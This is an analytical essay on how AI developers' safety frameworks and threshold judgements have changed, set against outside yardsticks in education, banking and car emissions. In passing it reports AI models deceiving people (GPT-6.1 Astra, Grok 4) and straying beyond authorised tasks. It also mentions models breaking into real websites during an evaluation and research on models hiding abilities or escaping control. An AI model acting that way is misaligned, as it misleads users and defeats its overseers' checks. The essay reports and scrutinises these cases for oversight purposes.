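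The rewrite does not seem to have changed the verdict on either model. OpenAI judged both to be below High in every area it still tracked, and the 2023 rules would also have allowed the release of a model rated Medium. Removing the lower levels mainly left outsiders with less information, because a run of Medium ratings had shown roughly how close each model was to High. OpenAI's reason, which is fair, was that Low and Medium did not require any safeguards.

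OpenAI loosened its framework more when it dropped persuasion. It had rated several models Medium for persuasion, one step below the level that would have blocked a release. It argued that the framework should cover only severe harms that were new, measurable and hard to reverse, and that it could handle persuasion through its usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Two well-informed companies drew opposite conclusions at about the same time, so either choice was consistent with the evidence.

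OpenAI also narrowed the High level for biology. In 2023, a model could reach High by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by enabling someone with basic training to make a known one. In 2025, only helping people with basic training still counted as High, while helping experts counted as Critical if the new threat was highly dangerous. A model that helped experts create a new but less dangerous threat would therefore have reached High only under the 2023 wording.

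Some of the changes tightened the framework. OpenAI added a written report on safeguards to its existing process and began research on models that hide their abilities or undermine the controls on them. It then added the risk threshold in its May 2026 governance document and was rewriting the framework again that August.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Most of the additions made the framework stricter. The February version recommended a level of security for each threshold and began to cover models that might deceive their developers. The September version added a threshold for manipulation and extended safety reviews to large-scale use of some models inside the company.

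Google DeepMind's main easing resembles Anthropic's. In 2024 it aimed to test its models for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of further training. From February 2025 it promised only to test its most powerful models regularly. Anthropic had at least given a reason for its longer interval and replaced the old number with a new one. Google DeepMind's new wording sets no interval, so there is no deadline for a test to miss.

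The framework Meta published in February 2025 reserved its highest level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A very dangerous model could therefore stay below that level if attackers had another way to carry out the same attack.

xAI published a draft that same month and promised a revised version within three months, but did not produce one until August. The August version contained firm numbers, which most other developers avoid. One of them required the company's models to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. At around the same time xAI reported that its leading model, Grok 4, had lied in 43% of cases. A number makes any later easing obvious, but a company can also set it where its current model already passes.

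### Clauses about rivals

Almost all of these companies now let their rivals' behaviour affect their own obligations. Since its April 2025 rewrite, OpenAI has allowed itself to relax its safeguards after a rival's release. Google DeepMind wrote that year that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether the rest of the field did. Meta's word "uniquely" has a similar effect, since a rival's release can mean that a dangerous ability is no longer unique.

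The case for such clauses is that a company achieves little by withholding something attackers can already get elsewhere. But if one careless company releases a dangerous model, a second may lower its safeguards in response, and a third can then cite both to justify lowering its own. OpenAI limits this risk by requiring that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's, but a company can meet that condition and still end up well below its original standard.

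Anthropic's current clauses are more unusual because they specify when it will hold back. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it promises to match them or delay. If a competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it promises to make a serious effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

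These promises don't cover the situation Anthropic says it fears most, in which it is level with a less careful rival. The 2025 policy would normally have required Anthropic to wait until its own safeguards were in place, unless the rival's conduct was dangerous enough to justify the exception. Anthropic's current policy doesn't commit it to any delay in that situation.

This became a practical question in November, when Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met based on models it expects to build. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses that threshold, so whether it must delay now depends largely on whether it has clear evidence of a lead. It will rarely have such evidence because companies keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic itself decides whether it does.

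## How do developers decide that a threshold has not been crossed?

Someone has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, however the company words it. When Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level AI researcher, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Its models had already passed most of its automated tests of this ability, so it could no longer use them to rule out that ability.

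### How the same words can produce an easier verdict

Threshold definitions rarely state how sure a developer must be that a model meets them. Suppose a threshold covers models that could replace an entry-level researcher, and the evidence suggests a 30% chance that a new model could. Whether the developer decides the threshold has been crossed then depends on how it treats that uncertainty.

| Chance that the model has crossed | Rule: crossed if more likely than not | Rule: crossed unless the developer is 95% sure it has not |
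|---|---|---|
| 3% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 30% | Not crossed | Crossed |
| 60% | Crossed | Crossed |

A developer that moves from the stricter rule to the laxer one eases the threshold without editing a word of it.

How sure a developer should be that a model has not crossed a threshold depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cause a loss of C, and treating a dangerous model as safe causes a loss of L. If p is the chance that the model has crossed, the developer should act as though it has whenever p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently, whenever p is above C ÷ (C + L). The cutoff is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 5% if missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad. For catastrophic risks, the right cutoff is surely closer to 5% than to 50%, at least from the public's point of view.

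OpenAI took the stricter approach in August, when it treated Astra as Critical before it was sure.

### When models exhaust the tests

Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold matters more as the tests get easier for models. A test of dangerous ability is usually most informative when the model fails. A model that can't carry out the simple steps of a research project can't carry out the whole project, but completing those steps doesn't show whether it can do the rest.

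Tests by the nonprofit evaluator METR show how quickly this happens. METR estimates the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberate tampering takes about four hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6, was "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", and METR does not give precise estimates beyond that point.

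Five tasks are too few. If a model completes three of them, its true success rate on tasks of that length could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. More long tasks would help, but METR needs a person to complete each one to establish how long it takes, and a 16-hour task takes at least two working days. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

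Developers can have many test scores even when they have few hard tests. In September, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied its results on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. It described these tests as a complement to the information from Anthropic. Someone still has to interpret the 212 scores, and two careful people could disagree about what they show.

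### The survey behind the Opus 4.6 verdict

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in any important field. It used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields because it understood AI research best. Its argument about every field therefore depended on whether the model could do the job of a junior researcher at Anthropic.

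METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) describes how Anthropic decided whether Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

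That answer is too broad, because an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 45%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that none of them thought the model likely to qualify. By the reasoning above, a 40% chance is far too high to treat the threshold as not crossed, unless the two possible mistakes are about equally bad.

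Five of the 16 survey participants at first answered differently from the rest. Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in its risk report: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

One of the five, however, had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be right, but the person still had not directly answered the question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after a follow-up, and one did not directly answer. METR removed the objection from an updated version of its review because it expected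 Anthropic to correct the sentence.

Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied more risk, which can bias the result even though it is reasonable to follow up when people seem to have misunderstood a question. Suppose four people misread the question, two imagining an easier threshold and two a harder one. The first pair would overrate the model and the second pair would underrate it. If the company checks only the alarming answers, it corrects only the first pair, so the final count understates the risk even though everyone is honest. Employees may also find it harder to defend a worrying answer in a conversation than to tick it on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

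The survey's wording may have influenced the answers. The form was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and began with a statement that staff's answers were one of the main inputs to the decision on ASL-4, the next level of safeguards. The crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it fair to mention the survey's purpose but suspected that the framing made low answers more likely. Anthropic's report also omitted the word "modest" when describing the improved software, which made the finding sound a little stronger than it was.

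The sample size is a real problem, though METR treated it as a minor one. If 18% of the company's researchers believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 15 would miss all of them about one time in 20.

A larger sample would not help if people are bad at judging the matter. METR's controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can estimate such effects on their own work. It was even more sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could judge how good it might become with better software. For future surveys, it recommended more respondents, neutral wording and either an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage. It also suggested that Anthropic track more objective measures, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on different parts of research.

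### Why METR agreed with the conclusion anyway

METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question, since progress might speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction of the research. METR thought it likely that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in other fields, such as biology, but Anthropic had not argued this explicitly and METR wanted to see the case for it.

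Even so, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Its reasons came mostly from outside Anthropic's report. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. Anthropic had also sent METR further material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found reassuring but not sufficient. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

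The verdict on Opus 4.6 was therefore very probably correct. But when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model, it did not yet have the evidence from months of public use. It had the survey, its own observations and tests that could no longer distinguish models below the threshold from those above it. A model with a 40% chance of meeting the threshold could have passed the same survey, and people would then have learned from its public use whether it met the threshold.

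To Anthropic's credit, it disclosed the five dissenting answers in the model's system card, the technical document it publishes with each release, and gave METR the survey questions. Outsiders would see few of these faults if a developer published only its conclusion.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic had dropped the entry-level threshold and was judging its models by how much they sped up AI progress. METR calls the relevant threshold Anthropic's "early warning threshold". The LessWrong forum post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the policy's definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that under the July version of the policy, the doubling must also plausibly be caused by AI doing research rather than by more computing power or other inputs.

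Applying this definition still took a lot of judgment, although it includes a number and so should leave less to judgment than asking whether a model could replace a colleague. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's best guess was slightly below two. Anthropic suspected that the true figure was lower still, but also thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

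METR had a point, because an estimate of 1.97 is barely below 2. METR's November estimate of a roughly doubled pace came with a range that Mowshowitz gives as 1.3 to 3. If the uncertainty is symmetric on a ratio scale, the middle of that range is the square root of 1.3 × 3, which is also about 1.97. The chance that the true figure was above 2 would then be a little under a half. A developer that declares a crossing only when one is more likely than not would not have declared one, but a developer that must be 95% sure the threshold has not been crossed would have declared one some time before.

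The estimate also depends on which models are included. According to Mowshowitz, it rose from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9 once the calculation included recent models that Anthropic used internally. A company that counted only its released models could have reported a comfortable margin using the same definition and accurate data.

Staff opinion remains hard to convert into the number the policy needs. Cotra reports that Anthropic employees informally put their own speed-up from AI at about 12 times. In her simple model, faster researchers improve algorithms only by the square root of their speed-up, because experiments also need computing power. Nine times as much research labour would therefore make algorithms improve three times as fast. If algorithms and training compute normally contribute equally to progress, the overall pace becomes (3 + 1) ÷ 2, or double. A speed-up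 of 12 gives about 2.2 and a speed-up of six gives about 1.7. Whether progress is judged to have doubled could therefore depend on whether employees feel six or 12 times faster, a difference hardly anyone can detect. Cotra adds that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so keeping up a doubled pace may by now take a speed-up of around ten.

METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold, but it also concluded that the catastrophic risks from them "were low". These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to be an early warning, so a model can cross it while posing little risk. Missing the warning is therefore less alarming than missing a catastrophe, but this also gives a developer a reason not to worry about recognizing a crossing slightly late.

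METR presented its own estimate as uncertain. Much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also hedged in what it told prospective investors. Cotra notes that, days before declaring the threshold met, the company told them only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### What else changed in the August report

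Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages and covers four threats. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's commentary, found that the ratings for two of them had risen since February, though neither went above "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", with noticeably less conviction, because the best tests no longer told Anthropic much. (METR's reviewers had summarised the February conclusion as "very low", although one passage they quoted from the report used "low".)

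The report also covered Model 2, a system Anthropic kept for internal use. Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's general index of ability, but it scored 62.8% against 50.3% on a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz considered the latter a big jump and guessed that the index understated Model 2's ability because Anthropic had built it for a narrower purpose. The second measure seems more relevant to a threshold about AI research, but the threshold refers to the overall pace of progress, so Anthropic had to weigh the two measures against each other.

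Anthropic raised the rating that attracted most attention, for misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". This rating covers harm that an AI system causes deliberately, such as by sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of its developer's control.

As Mowshowitz describes the argument, Anthropic divided the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. The expected harm from each is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are guesses. If a flaw has a 2% chance of existing and would cause 10,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 10 if safeguards prevent 95% of that harm and 100 if they prevent only half.

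Anthropic thought its arguments pointed to "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. In particular, the arguments relied on the claim that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and the company acknowledged that several other claims would fail if this one did. Anthropic treated its doubt as a reason to choose the less favorable conclusion, which it had not done with the survey in February.

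Mowshowitz agreed that the uncertainty justified "low", but doubted one supporting argument, that Anthropic would notice a model behaving badly. He pointed out that in one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites three times. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after the events at OpenAI.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also thought the "low" risk rating was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the rating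 will become less reliable as the models improve, because it depends mainly on the models' limited abilities.

Anthropic raised the rating against its own interest, when it could have defended leaving it unchanged. But a "low" rating still allowed the company to continue, so the change brought it some bad publicity and little else. The change is better evidence that Anthropic will report growing doubt than that it would stop because of that doubt.

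### Eleven months without biology filters

The second rating to rise concerned known types of chemical and biological weapons, and it rose because of a mistake. In May 2025 Anthropic began using filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make such weapons. But until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

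A setting intended for internal use had switched off both filtering and logging on those platforms, so Anthropic's ordinary reviews did not cover the traffic. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted these users, but according to Anthropic, many of those firms could not have screened out the kind of person the filters were meant to stop.

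When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had one of its models search every message people had sent while the filters were off. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers, leaving 62 others. These numbers are small for so much traffic, but a model's search can miss things, and nobody could have known the result during the gap itself.

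For most of a year, Anthropic believed that it met a safeguard standard that it did not fully meet. It assumed in its February risk report that the protection was in place, and in August it retroactively revised that rating. If the company had decided to exempt contractors from the filters, it would have had to write the exemption into its policy or its public account of the safeguards, where critics could have objected. The setting had the same effect but appeared in neither, so an outsider comparing versions of the policy would not have found it.

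There is no sign that commercial pressure caused the gap, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily. Constantin thought it the most serious thing in the report, but most news coverage led with the misalignment rating. A company that wanted to avoid embarrassment could have said much less. Commercial pressure can still prolong such a mistake, though, because a developer that benefits from believing its safeguards work has less reason to look for places where they don't.

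### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This is the clearest recent case of a developer deciding against releasing its own model. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

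OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and it still gave up a planned release. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers always find a way to pass their own models. But it is limited evidence, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the company lost only weeks. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason not to release it. A model that could help with weapons but otherwise behaved perfectly would be a harder test.

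The decision also had little to do with the capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework. Mowshowitz has come to expect this from the leading companies. He expects a developer to change a threshold, or otherwise get around it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed even if it technically hasn't. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly made good release decisions this way, but he would still like them to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count. A developer that relies on its own judgement of the danger will do well as long as that judgement is good, but outsiders will have no fixed rule for telling when it no longer is.

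## Which outside yardsticks have stayed fixed under pressure?

When a developer judges its own models, outsiders have nothing fixed to compare its judgments against. People who oversee schools, banks and carmakers have had the same problem, and they have often turned to an external anchor, a measure that the party being judged doesn't control. Some anchors have held for decades, while others have drifted nearly as badly as the standards they were supposed to check. Whether an anchor holds depends largely on who controls it, what people gain from a good result, how much of its content is secret, and how its keepers update it while keeping results comparable with earlier years.

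### Why states could not bend NAEP

Because NAEP carried no consequences, states had little reason to manipulate their results. In 2001, the House and the Senate each passed a version of the No Child Left Behind Act that would have rewarded or penalised states partly on their NAEP trends. According to the Congressional Research Service, the final Act left those provisions out. If they had stayed in, states would have had a reason to prepare pupils for NAEP as well as for their own tests, and researchers could no longer have relied on NAEP to expose inflated scores. The U.S. Code's *Title 20—Education* also bars federal officials from using NAEP to reward or punish pupils, teachers, schools or districts.

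A state would find it hard to cheat on NAEP. NCES tests a random sample and keeps the results of individual schools confidential. Contractors now give NAEP's state tests, which local teachers used to give. Teachers also have little material for coaching pupils, because NCES can withhold questions from the public for ten years, or longer if it needs them to measure long-term trends. Parents can ask to see the questions, but only in a secure room and without taking copies, and anyone who leaks them can face a felony charge.

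The National Assessment Governing Board sets policy for NAEP and has the final say over every test question. The U.S. Code makes it independent of the education secretary, but the secretary appoints its 25 voting members. The secretary must fill each vacancy from people nominated by organisations that represent the relevant group, such as teachers or governors. Seven of the seats go to governors, state legislators and state education officials, so states have some influence over the test but no single state can control it.

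The drawback of the low stakes is that pupils may not try hard and parents can excuse them from the test. Consistently low effort does little to distort the trend in scores, but if pupils try less each year, their scores will fall even if they know as much as before.

### Changing a test without losing the trend

A test that runs for decades has to change, and even a small change can look like a large drop in learning. In 1986, NAEP reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell steeply from 1984. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that a panel of 15 experts attributed the drop mostly to changes in the test, which was given 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and included more background questions. One panel member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, thought the decline was real and pointed to schools' move away from phonics. The chairman, Edward Haertel,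 answered that curricula don't change that fast.

NAEP's administrators tested pupils again in 1988 to find out whether the 1986 drop in reading scores was real, and scores were back at their 1984 level. They still found a slight decline in 1986, which they did not fully understand, but they attributed most of the original drop to asking old questions in a new context. Rothman (1990) reports in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that the final report concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." According to Zwick (1992), the episode made NAEP much more cautious about changes that seem trivial.

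NAEP eventually had to change, so its administrators came to rely on bridge studies, in which comparable groups of pupils take the old and new versions at the same time. The largest came in 2017, when NCES moved the mathematics and reading tests for grades 4 and 8 from paper to tablets. It randomly assigned pupils within each school to one or the other. NCES (2018) put the samples at roughly 40,000 pupils on paper and 150,000 on tablets for each subject and grade, in a letter to Louisiana's schools superintendent. The tablet version was harder. The average share of correct answers was 5.3 percentage points higher on paper in grade 4 reading and 1.9 points higher in grade 8 reading.

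NCES connected the new scores to the old ones in two steps, described on NAEP's website. Suppose pupils averaged 240 on paper in 2015, and questions used in both years show that the 2017 paper group averages 241, a gain of one point. If NCES ignored the change of format, the tablet group would average only 236. But pupils were given tablets at random, so the two groups should know about the same amount. NCES can therefore attribute the five-point difference to the tablet and set that group's average at 241 too. Without the paper group, pupils would seem to have lost four points.

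One national adjustment might not suit every state, so NCES compared paper and tablet results in 52 states and other jurisdictions, for both subjects and grades. Of the 208 differences, 21 were statistically significant, but only two were after NCES corrected for the number of comparisons. NCES concluded that sampling could largely explain the variation. But at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce only about ten significant differences. In eight of the 21 cases, paper and tablet results led to different conclusions about the state's progress, and in seven of those the tablet results were more favorable. The national trend looks secure, but a few states' results were probably slightly too high.

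The more recent *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study*, by Donoghue and Xu, describes how the twelfth-grade test moved from one portable computer to another with identical questions. Just over half the pupils stayed on the old device, so that their results alone could continue the trend if the link between the two devices failed. The link held, as average scores on the two devices differed by half a point or less, well within what chance would produce.

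Sometimes the old and new versions of a test differ too much for their results to be compared. NAEP's writing test started a new trend line after it went digital, according to a former NCES commissioner in Education Week's *NAEP* (2018). Starting a new trend line gives up comparisons with earlier results, but at least readers can see that the comparisons have been lost.

### Who pays for the yardstick

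There is little sign that states have ever distorted NAEP, but the federal government funds it and can cut its resources. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, a December 2026 report by Congress's audit office, found that NCES, which runs NAEP, went from 104 staff to 12 between January 2025 and January 2026. The Education Department also ended 108 contracts at the institute that houses NCES, without consulting its acting director. After finding that it lacked certain skills, the institute rehired at least seven of the people it had laid off, but it still has no plan for the staff it needs.

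DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wanted to halve NAEP's costs, according to KQED. In spring 2025 its governing board kept the main reading and mathematics tests and cancelled others, including the 2028 fourth-grade science test. A year later the board restored the 2032 state-level reading and mathematics tests for twelfth-graders, as K-12 Dive (2026) reports, and offered states extra results in civics and science.

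The biggest loss is the long-term trend assessment, a separate test designed to compare results over decades. Education Week reported that the administration cancelled a round in February 2025 for 17-year-olds, an age group the test had covered for more than 50 years. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Assessment Schedule* (2026) lists no long-term trend tests between 2028 and 2032 for any age group. Federal law still requires NCES to continue the assessment at ages 9, 13 and 17.

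The cuts also came just before a complicated change to the main test. In *What's on the Horizon for the 2026 Nation's Report Card*, Soldner and Muldoon (2026) list new frameworks for both subjects, the use of schools' own devices and automated scoring in reading. NCES planned a study to separate the effects of the new devices and frameworks from changes in what pupils know. In May 2026, scoring was nearly complete and the bridge analysis was about to begin, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *May 2026 General Session Minutes and Committee Reports* (2026). The results are due in early 2027.

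If NAEP scores drop as strangely as they did in 1986, there may be too few people left to work out why. That is a likelier danger than someone interfering with the results, and none of this is evidence that anyone has.

### England's reference test

In England, the share of pupils getting good grades in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, rose almost every year from 1988 to 2011. People disagreed about whether pupils were learning more or examiners were getting more generous. The exams regulator, Ofqual, ended the rise by keeping each year's grades close to what pupils' results at age 11 predicted. This also meant that grades would hardly show any real improvement in secondary schools.

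The National Reference Test, which began in 2017, is meant to detect such improvements. *National Reference Test results digest 2026* (Burge and Benson, 2026) reports that each year about 13,500 pupils in some 350 schools take a short test in English or mathematics a few months before their GCSEs. Each subject has eight booklets, and every question appears in two of them, which lets researchers place all the pupils on one scale. Many questions are reused from year to year. In 2017, researchers found the scores on this scale that matched three GCSE grades, and every year since they have estimated how many pupils reach those scores.

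Even repeated questions can become easier or harder. In 2026 the researchers dropped two English questions from the comparison with earlier years because markers had applied a different standard to one, and recent news may have influenced pupils' answers to the other.

Ofqual's *The National Reference Test*, a guide for teachers, calls the test "no-stakes". Pupils and schools get no results, so nobody gains from a good one. But pupils seem to have responded to the lack of stakes. In 2026 they reported trying less hard than pupils had in 2017, and the share of selected pupils who completed the test had fallen from 88% to just over 80%.

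The test has changed grading. In the 2026 test, 23.9% of pupils performed at or above the mathematics standard for grade 7, a high grade, compared with 19.9% in 2017. Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) records that the regulator told exam boards to take this into account, which lowered the marks needed for grades 5 to 9. The lower boundaries kept the standard where it was, although they may look like grade inflation. If pupils improve and the share of top grades stays the same, each pupil has to know more to get one. Without the test, Ofqual would have had much less evidence that the change was justified.

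Ofqual did not make the opposite change in English, where the share reaching the grade 4 standard had fallen from 69.9% to 66.1%. It decided the results showed no clear and sustained trend. English scores have not kept falling, but all of the last five results were at least three points below the 2017 level.

The evidence for a rise in mathematics was not obviously stronger. Pupils tend to do badly in the first year of a new exam and then recover as teachers get used to it, so part of the rise since 2017 may reflect familiarity with the exam. Since 2019, when Ofqual expected the exam to have settled, the rise is only 1.3 points. Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 1.3 points, so the difference between two estimates has a margin of about 1.8 (√(1.3² + 1.3²)). The rise since 2019 could therefore be chance, though Ofqual also relied on the pattern across all the years.

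In Ofqual's defence, it had also waited on mathematics, making no change in 2019, 2024 or 2025 although results were significantly above those of 2017. Lower effort may also explain part of the fall in English, but it cannot explain a rise in mathematics. However, Ofqual says it aims to treat rises and falls alike, and lowering grades would have been far less popular than raising them. Even though the measure stayed fixed, Ofqual still has to decide under pressure when to act on it.

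### The average that every state beat

American schools had an older outside yardstick, the national average on commercial tests, and it failed badly in the 1980s. John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, was surprised that his state kept scoring above average when it ranked low on other measures, so he surveyed the rest of the country. In 1987 he reported in *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* that all 50 states were above average.

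All 50 states could beat a test's "national average" because it was the average of a sample of pupils, known as the norm group, whom the publisher had tested years before. Education Week reported at the time that most publishers replaced the norm group only every five to seven years. The publisher CTB/McGraw-Hill, defending its tests, told Education Week that scores on its California Achievement Test had risen by about ten percentile points between 1978 and 1985. A typical pupil in 1985 would then have been at about the 60th percentile of the 1978 norms. A state whose typical pupil was at the 43rd percentile nationally in 1985 would have been at about the 53rd on the old norms, and could have called itself above average.

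The publisher insisted that the gains were real, while Cannell thought teachers were concentrating on material they knew the test would cover. According to Education Week, he also accused publishers of neglecting basic security and some educators of letting teachers see the questions. Old norms cannot settle the argument, because a ten-point gain looks the same on them whether it comes from learning or from familiarity with the test. Robert Linn, a testing researcher quoted in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, concluded in 2000 that the results of that decade had given "an inflated impression of student achievement".

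Cannell wanted publishers to set new norms every year. That would have kept the average up to date but hidden any national progress, since the average would have risen with pupils' scores. Publishers had little commercial reason to update the norms quickly, because their customers were the school systems whose scores looked good.

The affair did strengthen the case for a better yardstick. In October 1988 Education Week reported that a board representing 15 southern states saw the high scores as a reason to expand NAEP to compare states. A law signed that April had already set up a trial of such comparisons.

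### Banks that estimated their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that losses don't fall on depositors or taxpayers. Riskier loans require more capital. Under the international Basel II rules, which took effect in Europe in 2007, large banks could estimate much of that risk with their own models. A lower estimate reduced the capital a bank needed, which left more money for lending or dividends.

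German banks switched to their own models at different times, which let Behn, Haselmann and Vig compare loans made under the old and new systems in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016). Default rates were half a percentage point to one percentage point higher than the models predicted. Loans under the models required less capital but defaulted more often. They also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew the loans were risky.

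Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared banks' estimates of the chance of default on large American loans that several banks had made jointly. Since the banks in each loan were judging the same borrower, differences between borrowers could not explain why their estimates differed. Banks that were short of capital, and so had the most to gain from low estimates, tended to give lower ones. Across a portfolio, the gap could be as large as a percentage point.

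In 2017 regulators agreed on a limit called the output floor. A bank can still use its models, but its total risk-weighted lending, the figure that determines its capital, cannot fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard formula gives. Suppose a bank lends €100 million to companies to which the standard formula gives full weight, and the bank's model gives them a weight of 40%. If the bank made no other loans and had to hold 8% in capital, it would need:

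| Method | Risk-weighted lending | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | €100m | €8.0m |
| Bank's own model | €40m | €3.2m |
| Own model with the full floor | €72.5m | €5.8m |

If the bank reduces its estimate further, to 30%, it still needs €5.8 million. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic estimate but doesn't eliminate the gain. A bank whose honest estimate was 90% could still reduce its required capital by reporting 75%.

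European Union law phases in the floor from 50% in 2025 to 55% in 2026 and the full 72.5% in 2030, with gentler treatment of some loans until the end of 2032. Britain postponed its start to January 2027. Canada moved faster and reached 67.5%, but its regulator froze the floor there in February 2025 because other countries were delaying, and promised banks at least two years' notice of any increase. Banks' influence and competition between countries can therefore still weaken the floor, but governments have to delay or dilute it publicly, unlike a bank's changes to its own default estimates, which can go unnoticed by outsiders.

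### Cars built for the laboratory

Until 2017, carmakers in Europe measured emissions with a laboratory test that had hardly changed since the 1990s. The car sat on rollers and followed the same sequence of speeds for about 20 minutes. Engineers knew the sequence in advance and could legally prepare the test car in ways that no ordinary driver would.

*From Laboratory to Road* (2016), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers and company fleets. It found that new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. Official figures had improved much faster than emissions on the road, much as Kentucky's test scores had risen faster than its pupils' learning.

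The ICCT also commissioned the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment and driving conditions could not explain Volkswagen's results.

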